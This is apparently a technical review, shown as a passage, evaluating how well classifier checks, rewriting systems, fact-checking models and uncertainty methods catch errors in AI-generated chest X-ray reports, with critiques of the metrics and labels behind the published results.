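| Finding | Classifier alone | All drafts | Drafts that passed | Drafts that passed at 0.8 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 55.6 | 42.2 | 52.6 (72%) | 51.7 (30%) |
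| Cardiomegaly | 57.6 | 66.8 | 73.7 (78%) | 81.3 (34%) |
| Consolidation | 23.5 | 5.6 | 5.8 (76%) | 1.6 (65%) |
| Edema | 62.1 | 55.6 | 64.6 (80%) | 74.1 (45%) |
| Pleural effusion | 71.9 | 63.8 | 74.7 (80%) | 83.5 (57%) |
| Average | 54.1 | 46.8 | 54.3 | 58.4 |

On average, drafts that passed were more accurate than unfiltered ones, and drafts that passed the stricter rule were more accurate still. But the stricter rule also cut the share of drafts passing for any single finding from 72–80% to 30–65%, depending on the finding. Only 30% passed for atelectasis, so at most 30% can have passed for all five findings. If the five results were independent, under 2% would have passed for all five.

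A draft passes only if its label matches the classifier's, so the F1 for passed drafts, in the first column, is also the classifier's F1 on those films. It averaged 54.3, compared with 54.1 for the classifier on all the test films. A reader who ignored GenX and used the classifier's labels for every film would therefore have done about as well, on average, as one who used only the drafts that passed. But when GenX agreed with the classifier, the classifier's labels were much more reliable for cardiomegaly and much less reliable for consolidation.

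F1 for consolidation barely changed under the first rule and fell to 1.6 under the second. Part of that fall may come from how the researchers scored the check, rather than from a failure to find errors. GenX rarely identified consolidation correctly, and when the classifier detected a case that a draft had missed, the check removed that draft from the passed group, as it should. If a generator never reported consolidation and the classifier detected 90% of cases, the check would flag 90% of the misses. But F1 for the passed drafts would be zero, because none of them would correctly report consolidation.

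With the 14-label classifier, passed drafts averaged only 42.3. Most of the decline came from cardiomegaly, where F1 fell from 66.8 to 53.3, and atelectasis, where it fell from 42.2 to 31.8. The classifier's own F1 for cardiomegaly was only 40.3, considerably lower than that of the drafts it was checking.

### Why F1 on passed drafts isn't enough

A hospital wants to know what share of wrong drafts the check catches and what share of its flags are right. Warr and colleagues give neither figure, and nobody can work them out from F1 and the share passing. Here are two invented checks on the same 1,000 drafts:

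| | All drafts | Passed by check A | Passed by check B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly affirm an effusion | 180 | 120 | 180 |
| Correctly don't affirm one | 620 | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong about effusion | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both checks pass 80% of drafts and raise F1 from 0.64 to 0.75. These figures are very close to Warr and colleagues' real figures for effusion. Each check flags 200 drafts, but check A flags 120 of the 200 wrong drafts and check B flags only 80. So 60% of check A's flags are right, compared with 40% of check B's.

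F1 can't distinguish Check A from Check B because it leaves out drafts that correctly report no effusion. Check B raises most of its false flags on those drafts, so those flags don't affect its score. Check A raises most of its false flags on drafts that correctly affirm an effusion, which lowers its F1 and offsets the gain from the extra errors it catches. To compare the checks, researchers would have to count the errors among both the drafts that failed and those that passed. Under the stricter rule, they would also have to separate flags from deferrals.

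### CheXPoT

Some newer systems go beyond flagging and rewrite the draft. Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026), in *CheXPoT*, built one from a standard image classifier and several language models. It works in four steps:

1. RadGraph and a language model break the draft into short claims, such as "a pleural effusion exists" or "there is no pneumothorax".
2. The classifier marks each of 14 labels present or absent, and a heat map supplies the most representative point on the film for each label.
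3. A second language model writes a small program to test the claims against the classifier's results. It knows how the table of results is laid out but not what it contains, so it can't adjust the program to suit the answers. Claims that the table can't settle are left alone.
4. A language model rewrites the draft to match the answers.

The process took about nine seconds and cost less than a cent per report. In the paper's worked example, the draft mentions a right-sided chest tube and a pleural effusion. The table has no entry for chest tubes, so the program returns no result for the tube, but it does return negative results for support devices and effusion. The heat maps give the same point, near a corner of the film, for eight of the 14 labels, including cardiomegaly, fracture and atelectasis, so they can't have given the program much information about location.

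Guo and colleagues ran CheXPoT on draft reports for 4,145 films from CheXpert Plus, an expanded version of Stanford's CheXpert archive that includes the reports. Micro F1 rose from 23.0% to 49.4% for MedGemma's drafts, from 21.0% to 45.3% for MAIRA-2's, and from 6.3% to 19.4% for the older medical model LLaVA-Med's.

Those are large gains, but most of them come from a label that isn't a disease. CheXbert assigns "No Finding" to a report that mentions no abnormality, and this label accounts for 3,210 of the 5,852 positive labels in the test. These are the results for MedGemma (the last row is calculated from the paper's figures for each label):

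| Label | Positive labels | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 3,210 | 81.6% → 86.0% | 14.5% → 67.2% |
| Support devices | 630 | 19.1% → 20.6% | 86.7% → 76.7% |
| Lung opacity | 578 | 15.7% → 35.8% | 43.3% → 33.9% |
| Pleural effusion | 444 | 17.6% → 37.6% | 44.1% → 22.3% |
| Cardiomegaly | 188 | 12.2% → 23.2% | 53.2% → 35.1% |
| Pneumothorax | 101 | 8.5% → 34.9% | 31.7% → 14.9% |
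| All 14 labels | 5,852 | 19.2% → 46.8% | 28.5% → 52.4% |
| All except No Finding | 2,642 | about 15% → 22% | about 45% → 34% |

Without "No Finding", micro F1 rises only from about 22% to 27%, and recall falls. MedGemma tends to describe disease on films labeled normal. Deleting those descriptions turns a draft into a normal report, which counts as a correct "No Finding". A program that called every film normal would have a micro F1 of about 64%, well above CheXPoT's 49.4%.

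The paper reports no statistically significant fall in precision or F1 for MedGemma's drafts, but recall fell for several serious findings. Recall also fell with the other generators. For pneumothorax, it fell from 24.8% to 9.9% with MAIRA-2 and from 29.7% to 5.9% with LLaVA-Med. For effusion, it roughly halved with both.

#### The missing findings sections

The test has a suspiciously high share of normal films. "No Finding" applies to 77% of the test films but only 10% of the images in the archive, according to Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*. The other labels are correspondingly scarce. Effusion appears on 11% of the test films and 39% of the archive's images, and support devices on 15% and 52%.

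Guo and colleagues probably used labels taken from the findings section of each report, which only 47,328 of the archive's 187,711 reports have. If the labeller treated a missing section as a report with no abnormalities, about three quarters of all films would count as normal whatever they showed. Neither paper confirms this, but it would explain both the excess of normal films and the shortage of films with other labels.

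If that is what happened, many of MedGemma's "false" findings were real, and CheXPoT scored better by deleting them. At the archive's usual rate of 8.7%, the test films would include about 360 pneumothoraces, not 101. The classifier learned from the same kind of label, so it may also have learned to call diseased films normal.

### Delete or flag?

If the labels are correct, MedGemma's drafts affirmed a pneumothorax about 376 times, and 32 of those affirmations were right. After the rewrite, the reports affirmed one about 43 times, and 15 of those were right. If the rewrite added no affirmations, it deleted about 333, of which 316 were false and 17 were true.

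These results make a strong case for deleting findings rather than flagging them. About 95% of the deletions were correct, and the rewritten drafts would be much less likely to lead to a scan or a chest drain for a healthy patient. With flagging, radiologists would have had 333 flags to review in 4,145 drafts for pneumothorax alone. That is a lot of work to keep 17 correct statements, and people who review hundreds of flags tend to get careless.

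The argument against deletion is that those 17 statements were about pneumothorax, which can be fatal. A radiologist can check a false mention of pneumothorax against the film, but when a correct mention is deleted, the report still reads fluently and shows no sign that anything is missing. The radiologist may still notice the pneumothorax on the film, but the reader studies described earlier suggest that people rely on drafts at least somewhat.

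The earlier rule for weighing a flag against the burden of an extra look also applies to deletions. For pneumothorax, the chance that a deleted finding was real is 17/333, or about 5%, so deletion makes sense only if losing a real pneumothorax is less bad than taking about 20 extra looks, which is hard to defend. For effusion, CheXPoT deleted about 851 affirmations, 97 of them true, so deletion breaks even at about nine looks. A hospital might accept that for a trace of fluid but not for a large effusion, and the classifier's label doesn't distinguish the two. If the labels also miss real disease, more of the deleted findings were real and deletion is even harder to justify.

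For urgent findings, then, it is better to leave the sentence in the draft and mark it. Automatic deletion is easier to defend for minor findings, especially if the radiologist can see what the software removed. Wang and Li's voting scheme also reduced invented findings but increased omissions, and they describe it as a filter to use before human review.

#### Learning when to edit

*Learning a Rule Bank to Revise 3D CT Reports with Independent Evidence* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of revising CT reports in which a disagreement between a draft and a classifier does not by itself justify a change. A language model proposes rules for editing a particular generator's drafts. Each rule specifies which drafts qualify, what edit to make and, if needed, how strong the classifier's evidence must be. The software tries the rules on development scans and keeps those that improve the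 drafts. It also records which rule caused each edit, so a radiologist could trace it. The classifiers use different image encoders from the generators, which should make their errors less correlated.

The rules raised macro F1 from 46.2% to 57.7% for the generator SelfCue-KD, but only from 63.0% to 63.9% for NV-Reason-CT, whose better drafts left less to correct.

These edits mostly added findings, the opposite of what CheXPoT did, and they had the opposite side effect, more false findings. Liang and colleagues also scored the reports with GREEN, a language model that compares a report with the radiologist's and counts the errors. In the SelfCue-KD reports that the system changed, missing findings fell from 3.32 to 3.01 per report, but false findings rose from 1.22 to 1.71. By that count, the edits introduced more errors than they removed, even though F1 rose by more than 11 points. The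 researchers had also looked at the test data while developing the method, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

### Generators that check themselves

In other systems, the generator does much of the checking itself. *CogRad* (Khan, Maqsood and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four components, called agents. One scores regions of the film and 14 diseases, one examines suspicious regions more closely, one writes the report, and one, the Verifier, gives each sentence a confidence between 0 and 1. If any sentence scores below 0.5, the system raises every region's suspicion score by half and rewrites the whole report, up to twice.

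The results give little reason to trust the Verifier. On CheXpert Plus, 44.1% of the findings and devices mentioned in CogRad's reports were absent from the radiologists' reports, and CogRad missed 40.9% of those the radiologists mentioned. On OpenI, the figures were 43.7% and 43.9%. These are rates after the self-check, and the paper doesn't compare them with rates when the self-check is switched off. Khan and colleagues retrained the model without the Verifier's part of the training, but measured the effect only by how closely the wording matched the radiologists' reports. Without that training, BLEU-4, one such measure, fell from 0.316 to 0.310 on CheXpert Plus.

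The design also makes a useful check unlikely. All four components share an image encoder and are trained together, so an encoder error can affect both the report and the check. The Verifier is also trained to give 0.9 to every word of the radiologists' reports, with no examples of unsupported sentences. A Verifier that gave 0.9 to everything would meet that target perfectly without flagging any errors.

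Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification*, locate the part of the film that should support a statement, black it out and run the generator again. If the new draft still describes an effusion after that area is covered, the generator was probably relying on learned patterns. If the effusion disappears from the text, the statement depended on that part of the film.

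The masking test checks whether the generator used the image, not whether it read the image correctly. A generator that mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax will drop the pneumothorax from its report when the fold is covered. The method therefore combines the masking test with a separate judgement of whether the statement is true. The paper is inconsistent about what happens to a true statement that survives masking. The software rewrites it according to the text, but leaves it unchanged according to the formula.

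The method is weak at detecting hallucinations. On draft reports for MIMIC-CXR films, its AUROC for telling hallucinated content from sound content was between 0.57 and 0.64 across four generators, where 0.5 is chance. The paper also gives areas under the precision-recall curve of 79% to 94%, but random guessing on this measure would score the same as the share of items that are hallucinated. For LLaVA-Med's drafts, the method scored 94% on this measure with an AUROC of 0.62, so most of the 94% probably reflects how often the model was wrong.

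Zhou and colleagues report larger benefits from rewriting. For the generator InternVL-8B on MIMIC-CXR, micro F1 over five findings rose from 49.8% to 65.0%. But some results got worse. On OpenI, the same score for LLaVA-Med fell from 22.8% to 12.5%, and a sentence-level hallucination measure for Lingshu rose from 1.9% to 10.8%. InternVL-8B's improvement is surprisingly large given how weak the detector is. The rewriting step may contribute information of its own, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of detection.

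### When reports supply both the training labels and the answers

CheXPoT's evaluation is circular in a way that is common in this field. CheXbert labelled radiologists' reports to train the classifier, whose predictions then determined what to change in the drafts. CheXbert also labelled the rewritten drafts, and Guo and colleagues scored those labels against more CheXbert labels from radiologists' reports. They kept each patient's films in either the training set or the test set, which prevents the classifier from memorising the answers, but it can still learn radiologists' reporting habits and patterns in CheXbert's labels.

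For example, radiologists often leave out mild atelectasis, so the classifier learns to score it low. If a draft correctly mentions it, the check deletes the sentence. Because the answer key also lists it as negative, the test counts the deletion of a correct statement as an improvement.

Labels taken from reports often disagree with labels taken from the films themselves. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain and colleagues compared the two and found an average F1 between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on how they counted uncertain findings. In 65 cases the report affirmed an effusion that the film readers didn't see, often because the reporting radiologist knew from an earlier film that there had been one. In another example, the radiologist had missed an effusion. A check that found that error would be marked wrong if it were scored against the report. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from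 Radiology Reports* describes a similar comparison of 1,000 studies. In 239 of them the report counted as normal but the film readers disagreed, and in 194 the report counted as abnormal but the film readers found nothing.

Chambon and colleagues compared the kind of labels CheXPoT used, which CheXbert extracts from findings sections, with radiologists' readings of the films, and found a macro F1 of 0.44. Because F1 is the same whichever set of labels is treated as correct, a system that reproduced those radiologists' readings exactly would score only 0.44 against the report labels. A system that had learned radiologists' reporting habits could score higher. They recommended the findings labels for work on images because the alternatives scored even lower. But they tested only 154 studies, all with a findings section, so the recommendation doesn't cover studies without one, which are the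 majority.

Systems that check individual sentences have the same problem. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a verifier trained on automatic labels. These labels marked a generated sentence as correct if some sentence in the radiologist's report implied it, and as incorrect otherwise, so a true statement about something the radiologist left out was labeled an error. The tool that judged whether one sentence implied another was right 80% of the time on its own test. Similarly, a near-perfect result, such as the 0.997 concordance with ground-truth verification in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025), is only as reliable as the ground truth used to measure it.

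#### Changing the scorer changes the gain

Scoring with a second model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, as Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) found in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*. They trained a vision-language model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A separate language model received the checklist and one sentence from a report, but not the X-ray, and classified whether the checklist supported the sentence. During training, the first model was rewarded when that classification matched the label from the report.

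The researchers used the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so that guessing scores zero) to measure the gain from training. The gain was 3.8 points when measured with the model that had supplied the rewards, and 7.0 when measured with a medical model not used in training. The researchers then changed only the format of the finished checklists, putting the findings in a fixed order and marking every unmentioned finding as absent. After this change, the gain was 6.0 points with the reward model and 3.1 with the medical model.

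Most of that reversal came from the entries for unmentioned findings. When a checklist didn't mention effusion, one checking model accepted the correct sentence "no pleural effusion" 1% of the time, and another accepted it 97% of the time. An improvement measured by a single checker can therefore depend on how that checker handles findings the checklist doesn't mention.

We can roughly calculate from the study's results that the whole trained system rejected about 53% of the sentences that conflicted with the labels and 39% of those that matched them. This was on 273 pairs of films from new patients, with the independent medical model as the checker. The pairs were deliberately difficult, since the two films in each had the same labels for every finding but one. Even so, a check that rejects 39% of correct sentences would be unusable in a clinic. Vosoughi and colleagues took all their labels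 from reports, so these figures are open to the same doubts as the others.

### What radiologists have judged

No published study appears to have run a classifier check on generated chest X-ray drafts and then had radiologists use the films to decide which flags were right and which errors the check missed. The studies by Warr and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues used no clinicians to judge their results, nor did the studies of CheXPoT, CogRad and counter-evidence verification. RAD-LINTER was tested on reports written by people.

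The closest evidence comes from a small assessment in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026). Two physicians compared a generator's reports before and after the researchers added a method for grounding them in the image and in retrieved material. The method reduced some kinds of unsupported content, but whole reports still often contained errors. The comparison covered only 22 examinations and wasn't a formal blinded study, and the researchers had to match the annotations to the models afterwards by comparing the text. In a separate test, they gave the generator the correct findings from the radiologists' reports, and its hallucinations fell markedly. This suggests the generator could write an accurate report if given the correct findings. A classifier can improve on the generator's own findings only where it reads the film more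 accurately.

*HealthAgentBench* (2026) has a more reliable answer key but only ten cases. Three radiologists checked the original findings sections against the X-rays and the patients' earlier images, and the researchers then planted errors such as a wrong side or a reversed negation. AI agents have to correct these drafts. A language model judges each corrected draft five times, and the agent succeeds if at least three of the judgments find no clinically significant error. The benchmark is open to agents of any design, so a good result wouldn't show that a classifier's scores had helped.

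The larger reader studies, such as the one for *CPVB-RG*, in which three radiologists assessed 135 drafts, used drafts that no classifier had checked. They show how many errors the drafts contain. Running a check on the same drafts and comparing its results with the radiologists' existing judgements would show how many of those errors it catches.

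## Which errors can a classifier check not see?

The checks described so far compare a draft with a classifier on one question, whether a finding is present. Many errors don't change the answer, so they would pass even if the classifier and the labeller never made a mistake. Here is an invented draft for a patient who has fallen down the stairs:

> Breathing tube in satisfactory position. Small right pleural effusion, unchanged. No pneumothorax. Ribs intact. The effusion is probably due to heart failure.

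The film actually shows a large left effusion, which was small on yesterday's film. Three left ribs are broken, so the fluid is probably blood, and the tip of the breathing tube is too low. Suppose the classifier covers effusion, pneumothorax and support devices, and scores all three correctly. The draft report has six errors in five sentences, but it passes the check because it agrees with the classifier that there is an effusion and a support device but no pneumothorax.

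### What it would take to catch each error

The broken ribs are the simplest case. This classifier has no score for fractures, but a developer could add one, because the information is in the film. Sometimes the classifier already has a score that the check doesn't use. The one in RAD-LINTER has 18 outputs, and Cheng and colleagues used nine. Generators also invent fractures. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) includes a draft from the generator RaDialog that describes a broken sixth rib in a patient whose bones the radiologist had called intact. But developers need enough labelled films of each finding they add, and each one brings its own false flags.

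A classifier with more detailed outputs could also catch a finding reported on the wrong side. It would need separate scores for left and right, or an output that marks where the finding is, and the labeller would have to extract the side from the draft report. Telling one lobe of a lung from another is harder, because the lobes overlap on a frontal film.

An ordinary classifier score doesn't measure the size of a finding. Developers could train a classifier on graded labels, but there is no sharp border between "small" and "moderate", so many flags would be for differences of a single grade. It would probably make sense to flag an effusion only when the report calls it small and the classifier grades it as large, or the reverse.

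The usual "support devices" label is almost useless for checking the breathing tube. It records only that the patient has some device, so it is the same whether the tube is in the right place or the wrong one. The film usually shows where the tip is, but checking its position takes a tool that finds the tip and a landmark and measures the distance between them.

A classifier that receives a single film cannot test the word "unchanged", however many findings it covers. Testing it requires the earlier film and a model trained to compare two films, because the difference between two confidence scores doesn't measure a change in a finding's size. False comparisons are much easier to catch when there is no earlier film. Lim and colleagues report one such case, in which Lingshu wrote comparison statements after receiving a single film. A simple text rule could flag those statements, given a record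 of which films the generator received.

The last error is a wrong conclusion from a correct finding. A draft may correctly report an effusion but attribute it to heart failure when the fluid is blood from a fall. The two look much the same on an X-ray, and the fall is recorded in the patient's notes, so a better image classifier wouldn't help. Other wrong conclusions contradict the draft itself, as when the findings describe a pneumothorax and the impression reads "no acute abnormality". A check of the text alone can catch these.

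### Models that judge a statement against the film

Razi Mahmood and colleagues, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and several partner institutions, have spent some years on a different design, in which models take an X-ray and a statement from the draft report and predict whether the statement is true.

Mahmood, Machado Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports*, trained the first version on X-rays and reports from OpenI. They made fake reports in three ways: adding a sentence about a finding the report didn't contain, replacing a sentence about one finding with a sentence about another, or reversing a finding, so that "There is pneumothorax" became "There is no pneumothorax". A model called CLIP turned each X-ray and each sentence into a list of 512 numbers. A linear classifier then labelled the pair real or fake. It was right 84.2% of the time, compared with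 72% for labelling every sentence real.

The linear classifier has a serious limitation. It calculates

score = (weighted sum of the film's numbers) + (weighted sum of the sentence's numbers) + constant

so the film adds the same amount whatever the sentence is. If "There is pneumothorax" gets a more suspicious score than "There is no pneumothorax" on one film, it does so on every film. Such a classifier can learn which sentences are usually fake, but it can't match a sentence to a film, and it could never get a whole group right in Cheng and colleagues' test with groups of four. Mahmood and colleagues also tried neural networks, which don't have this limitation, and found similar accuracy. That suggests the fakes were fairly easy to spot without matching.

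The results on real drafts were poor. The researchers took 198 drafts from an existing generator and deleted every sentence that the classifier labelled fake. This made 60 drafts more similar to the radiologists' reports and 83 less similar, while 55 stayed the same. The paper reports this as a 16% improvement in quality because its formula counts the unchanged drafts as successes.

#### Adding the location

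The later model works on findings instead of sentences. Software reduces each statement to a standard entry, such as "yes, edema", and looks up the region of the film that the draft refers to. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking* again uses three kinds of fake, made by reversing a finding, moving it to a place where other patients have it, or substituting a finding the patient didn't have. This produced more than 27 million artificial examples.

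The model takes the film and the finding, predicts how likely the finding is to be real, and draws a box where it should be. The software then compares the box with the region named in the draft. For the effusion in the invented draft above, the model should put its box on the left, where it wouldn't overlap the draft's right-sided region. Only this comparison can expose a wrong side, because the model doesn't receive the location named in the draft.

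*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* reports an accuracy of 90% or more on four collections, in each of which fake findings far outnumber real ones. The third column below shows the accuracy a program would get by labelling every finding fake, if the test films had the same mix as the whole collection. Overlap is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.

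| Collection | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "fake" | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome | 92% | 85% | 0.54 |
| MS-CXR | 94% | 92% | 0.53 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 92% | 87% | 0.57 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90% | 73% | 0.49 |

The model clearly learned something on VinDr-CXR, but its 94% on MS-CXR may be barely better than always giving the same answer. An overlap of 0.5 means two boxes of equal size share about two thirds of their area, which is enough to tell left from right but rather coarse for anything finer.

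#### The concordance of 0.997

The paper's best-known figure is a concordance of 0.997 between error scores based on the model's predictions and error scores based on the reference findings and locations. Half of each draft's score depended on the findings judged false, and half on how poorly the boxes overlapped. Concordance measures how close the two sets of scores are to being equal, and is 1 if they are identical.

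The paper prints 28 pairs of scores, one for each of seven generators on each of four collections, and every score is an average over all the films. The concordance of those pairs is 0.997, so the figure evidently comes from them. It therefore doesn't measure agreement on single reports. If the model gives 0.8 to a good draft that should score 0.2, and 0.2 to a bad draft that should score 0.8, it is badly wrong about both, but the averages match.

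Even for averages, the figure is less impressive than it looks, because scores differ widely between collections. They run from about 0.30 to 0.47 on two of the collections and from 0.54 to 0.74 on the other two. Giving every generator the average reference score for its collection, without using the model, would produce a concordance of about 0.90. The remaining agreement is still good, and the model might be useful for comparing generators. But a radiologist checking one draft needs to know how often the model's flags are right, which the concordance doesn't measure.

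The method also doesn't detect omissions, because it tests only the findings in the draft. Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports*, an earlier account of the same model. They also restricted the reference findings to those that matched findings in the draft, so a draft that left out a pneumothorax lost no points in either calculation. For the generators that both papers cover, each 2025 score is one minus the 2024 score, so the same restriction applies to the 0.997.

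The 2024 paper also tried correcting drafts, and reported gains of around 40% in similarity to the radiologists' reports. But in one of its examples, a draft ruled out four findings in one sentence, and the model marked the denial of pneumothorax as false. The software deleted the word "pneumothorax", and a language model tidied the sentence, which now ruled out the other three findings "or other significant abnormalities". A doctor reading it would still conclude that there was no pneumothorax.

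### Measuring tubes

The tip of a breathing tube should sit about 3 to 7 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. If it is too low, the tube may supply air to only one lung. *FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that checks this distance. A language model finds the measurement in the draft report and writes a short program to repeat it. The program uses one image model to detect whether the film shows a tube and another to locate the tip and the carina. It then converts the distance from pixels to centimetres. The software corrects the number in the draft, or removes the mention of the tube if the first image model finds none. A fixed rule determines whether the position is acceptable, because the language model, GPT-4o mini, couldn't reliably tell whether a number was above or below a limit.

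Across 11 generators, the average error fell from 1.93 cm to 0.82 cm, a 58% reduction. The paper calls this a 135% improvement because it divides the fall by the new error instead of the old one. The better generators gained less (MedVersa went from 1.07 cm to 0.86 cm), and RadFM's error grew from 0.65 cm to 1.04 cm. An error of 0.8 cm can still matter near a limit. A tube 2.5 cm above the carina is too low, but it would pass if it were measured at 3.3 cm. Radiologists reviewed 20 failures and found that the tool had picked the wrong tube in 12, haze had hidden the carina in seven, and the patient was rotated in one.

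FactCheXcker acts only if the draft mentions a breathing tube. Heiman and colleagues also tried running it on every film, which found more of the tubes that drafts had omitted but significantly reduced precision. This narrow tool does what a presence score can't, but only for one device, and feeding tubes and catheters would each need something similar.

### Checks that use the generator

Another family of methods needs no second image model. These methods estimate how sure the generator was of each statement.

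RadFlag does this by repetition. The generator writes one draft at a low temperature, a setting that makes its output less random, and ten more at a higher temperature. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the draft. For the generator MedVersa, RadFlag flagged a sentence if fewer than six did. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold on 300 reports and tested it on another 208, with GPT-4 judging each sentence against the radiologist's report. (Clinicians agreed with GPT-4's judgements 84% of the time.) The results for MedVersa were:

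| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentence | 147 | 375 |
| Correct sentence | 54 | 852 |

Of RadFlag's flags, 73% were right, but it flagged only 28% of the hallucinated sentences. Among the sentences it didn't flag, 31% were hallucinated, compared with 37% of all sentences. It did well on devices, where it flagged 54 hallucinated sentences and nine correct ones. On pleural findings, which include effusion and pneumothorax, it flagged nine hallucinated sentences and seven correct ones.

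By design, RadFlag doesn't look for omissions. It also counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match and ignores small differences in location, because the random drafts often get such details wrong even when the main draft is right. The method itself can't catch a mistake that the generator makes every time, since the ten extra drafts will repeat it.

*ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead uses numbers from inside the report generator, MedVersa. As MedVersa writes each token, one of its middle layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers. ReXTrust uses the lists for all the tokens in a statement to predict the probability that the statement is hallucinated. On reports from 58 patients it hadn't been trained on, its AUROC was 0.875, compared with 0.800 for RadFlag. For clinically significant statements, ReXTrust's AUROC was 0.896.

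ReXTrust was weaker on some of the most urgent statements. Among the statements where it was most confident, its F1 was 0.84 for effusion but 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes. Like RadFlag, it scores only what the draft states, so it can give a false "no pneumothorax" a high risk score but can't flag a pneumothorax that the draft never mentions, because there are no tokens to examine. A hospital would also need access to the generator's internals, which the vendor of a closed product may not give, and someone would have to train a new version of ReXTrust for each generator.

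### Giving the film and the draft to a vision-language model

A vision-language model can take the whole film and the whole draft as input. If it also had the earlier film and the patient's notes, it could in principle check every kind of error in the invented example. Results so far have been disappointing. *CorBenchX* (2025) tested several of these models on a collection of 26,326 reports in which DeepSeek-R1 had inserted common errors. The best model without extra training, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a detection accuracy of 50.6%. Its corrected reports scored above 0.9 on several measures of similarity to the originals, but high scores are easy to reach when most of the text was already right.

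In a more recent test, Lotfinia and colleagues used planted errors from *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which had GPT-4o insert mistakes into radiologists' reports. They asked models 696 times whether a sentence described the film, and 576 of the sentences contained a planted error, so the right answer was usually "no". Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B were about 29 percentage points more accurate than a language model that received no film, but their lead in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was less than one point and not statistically significant. They seem to have scored well by rejecting more sentences, whether or not the sentences were wrong.

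The same researchers gave two radiologists a balanced set of 200 questions about films. The radiologists answered 86% and 82% correctly, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. All the systems were open-weight models, and those in *CorBenchX* date from early 2025 or before, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. Anyone testing them should also run the test without the film, since accuracy alone would have made Gemma and Qwen look like useful checkers.

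### Proofreading the text

Language models are already very good at finding errors that can be detected from the text alone. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 on 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, about a tenth of them X-ray reports. Two senior radiologists had found such errors in 4.6% of the reports, including findings missing from the conclusion, conclusions that contradicted the findings, and wrong sides or units. Qwen3 caught 99% of the reports with an error, and 90% of the reports it flagged had one. On 300 reports that all contained errors, it categorized 96% of the errors correctly, compared with 45% to 67% for three radiologists who also had only the text. Each report took about six seconds and cost well under a cent.

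The result is unusually convincing because these errors are real, although people wrote all the reports. In drafts, proofreading should also catch the contradictions that a labeller hides when it merges several mentions of a finding into one label. But a draft can be consistent throughout and still be wrong about the film. The invented draft, for example, has no contradictions, so a proofreader would pass it. Wang and colleagues likewise exclude any error that only the image could reveal.

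### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Several of these results depend on errors that software inserted. Researchers plant errors because they then know exactly where the errors are, and because real errors are expensive to label. However, a check that finds planted errors may not find the ones that generators make.

In *ReXErr*, Rao and colleagues tried to make inserted errors resemble those in real AI-generated reports. They chose 12 kinds of error after working with radiologists and studying the mistakes in such reports. These include changing a side, severity, measurement or tube position, inventing a finding or device, and changing a finding from present to absent. A clinician reviewed 100 of the altered reports and judged that a person or an AI could plausibly have written 83 of them.

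The inserted errors still differ greatly from those a report generator makes. Their frequencies come from the sampling scheme, which put an invented device in a third of reports and a typing error in a quarter. Some imitate human dictation errors, such as "know focal consolidation", which a report generator is unlikely to write. None of the 12 kinds is a plain omission, where the draft doesn't mention a finding, even though omissions seem to be the larger problem in the better generators.

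Planted errors also tend to leave traces, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' first test. In one published *ReXErr* example, GPT-4o changed a tube's distance from 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm in the findings but left 4.3 cm in the impression. A proofreader could catch that without seeing the X-ray. A real error, such as an omission, may leave no sign in the text. In one of Lim and colleagues' cases, Lingshu's draft failed to report a 29-year-old man's large right pneumothorax, which the other generators described correctly.

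Real errors also depend on the film. A generator is more likely to invent an effusion where a shadow resembles one, and the same shadow may mislead the checker. Software that adds false effusions to reports at random will usually pick films that look nothing like effusion, so the errors are easier to catch. The 2023 fact-checking classifier fits this pattern. It was 84% accurate on planted errors but made more real drafts worse than better.

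No single set of planted errors could represent every generator. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, collected statements from six generators and compared them with the radiologists' reports. The reports contradicted 6% of the statements from Qwen3-VL-32B, 46% of those from MAIRA-2 and 98% of those from LLaVA-Med. Their own checking models also compare statements with a radiologist's report, so they can't check a draft before a radiologist has read the film. Planted errors are a reasonable way to train a check and to test whether it can detect a wrong side at all, but its detection rate in practice has to be measured on real drafts from the generator it will check.

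### Which check covers which error

In the table, "yes" means a check is designed to catch the error, not that it usually does. The table omits vision-language models because they can attempt to catch every error in it. Of the checks listed, only the classifier can detect a finding that the draft never mentions, which is a strong reason to keep it despite the errors it cannot see.

| Error in the draft | Classifier check | 2025 fact-checking model | FactCheXcker | RadFlag | ReXTrust | Text proofreading |
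|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported finding | If on the list | Yes | Breathing tubes only | If repeated drafts differ | Yes | If the draft contradicts itself |
| Missed finding that the draft denies | If on the list | Yes | No | If repeated drafts differ | Yes | If the draft contradicts itself |
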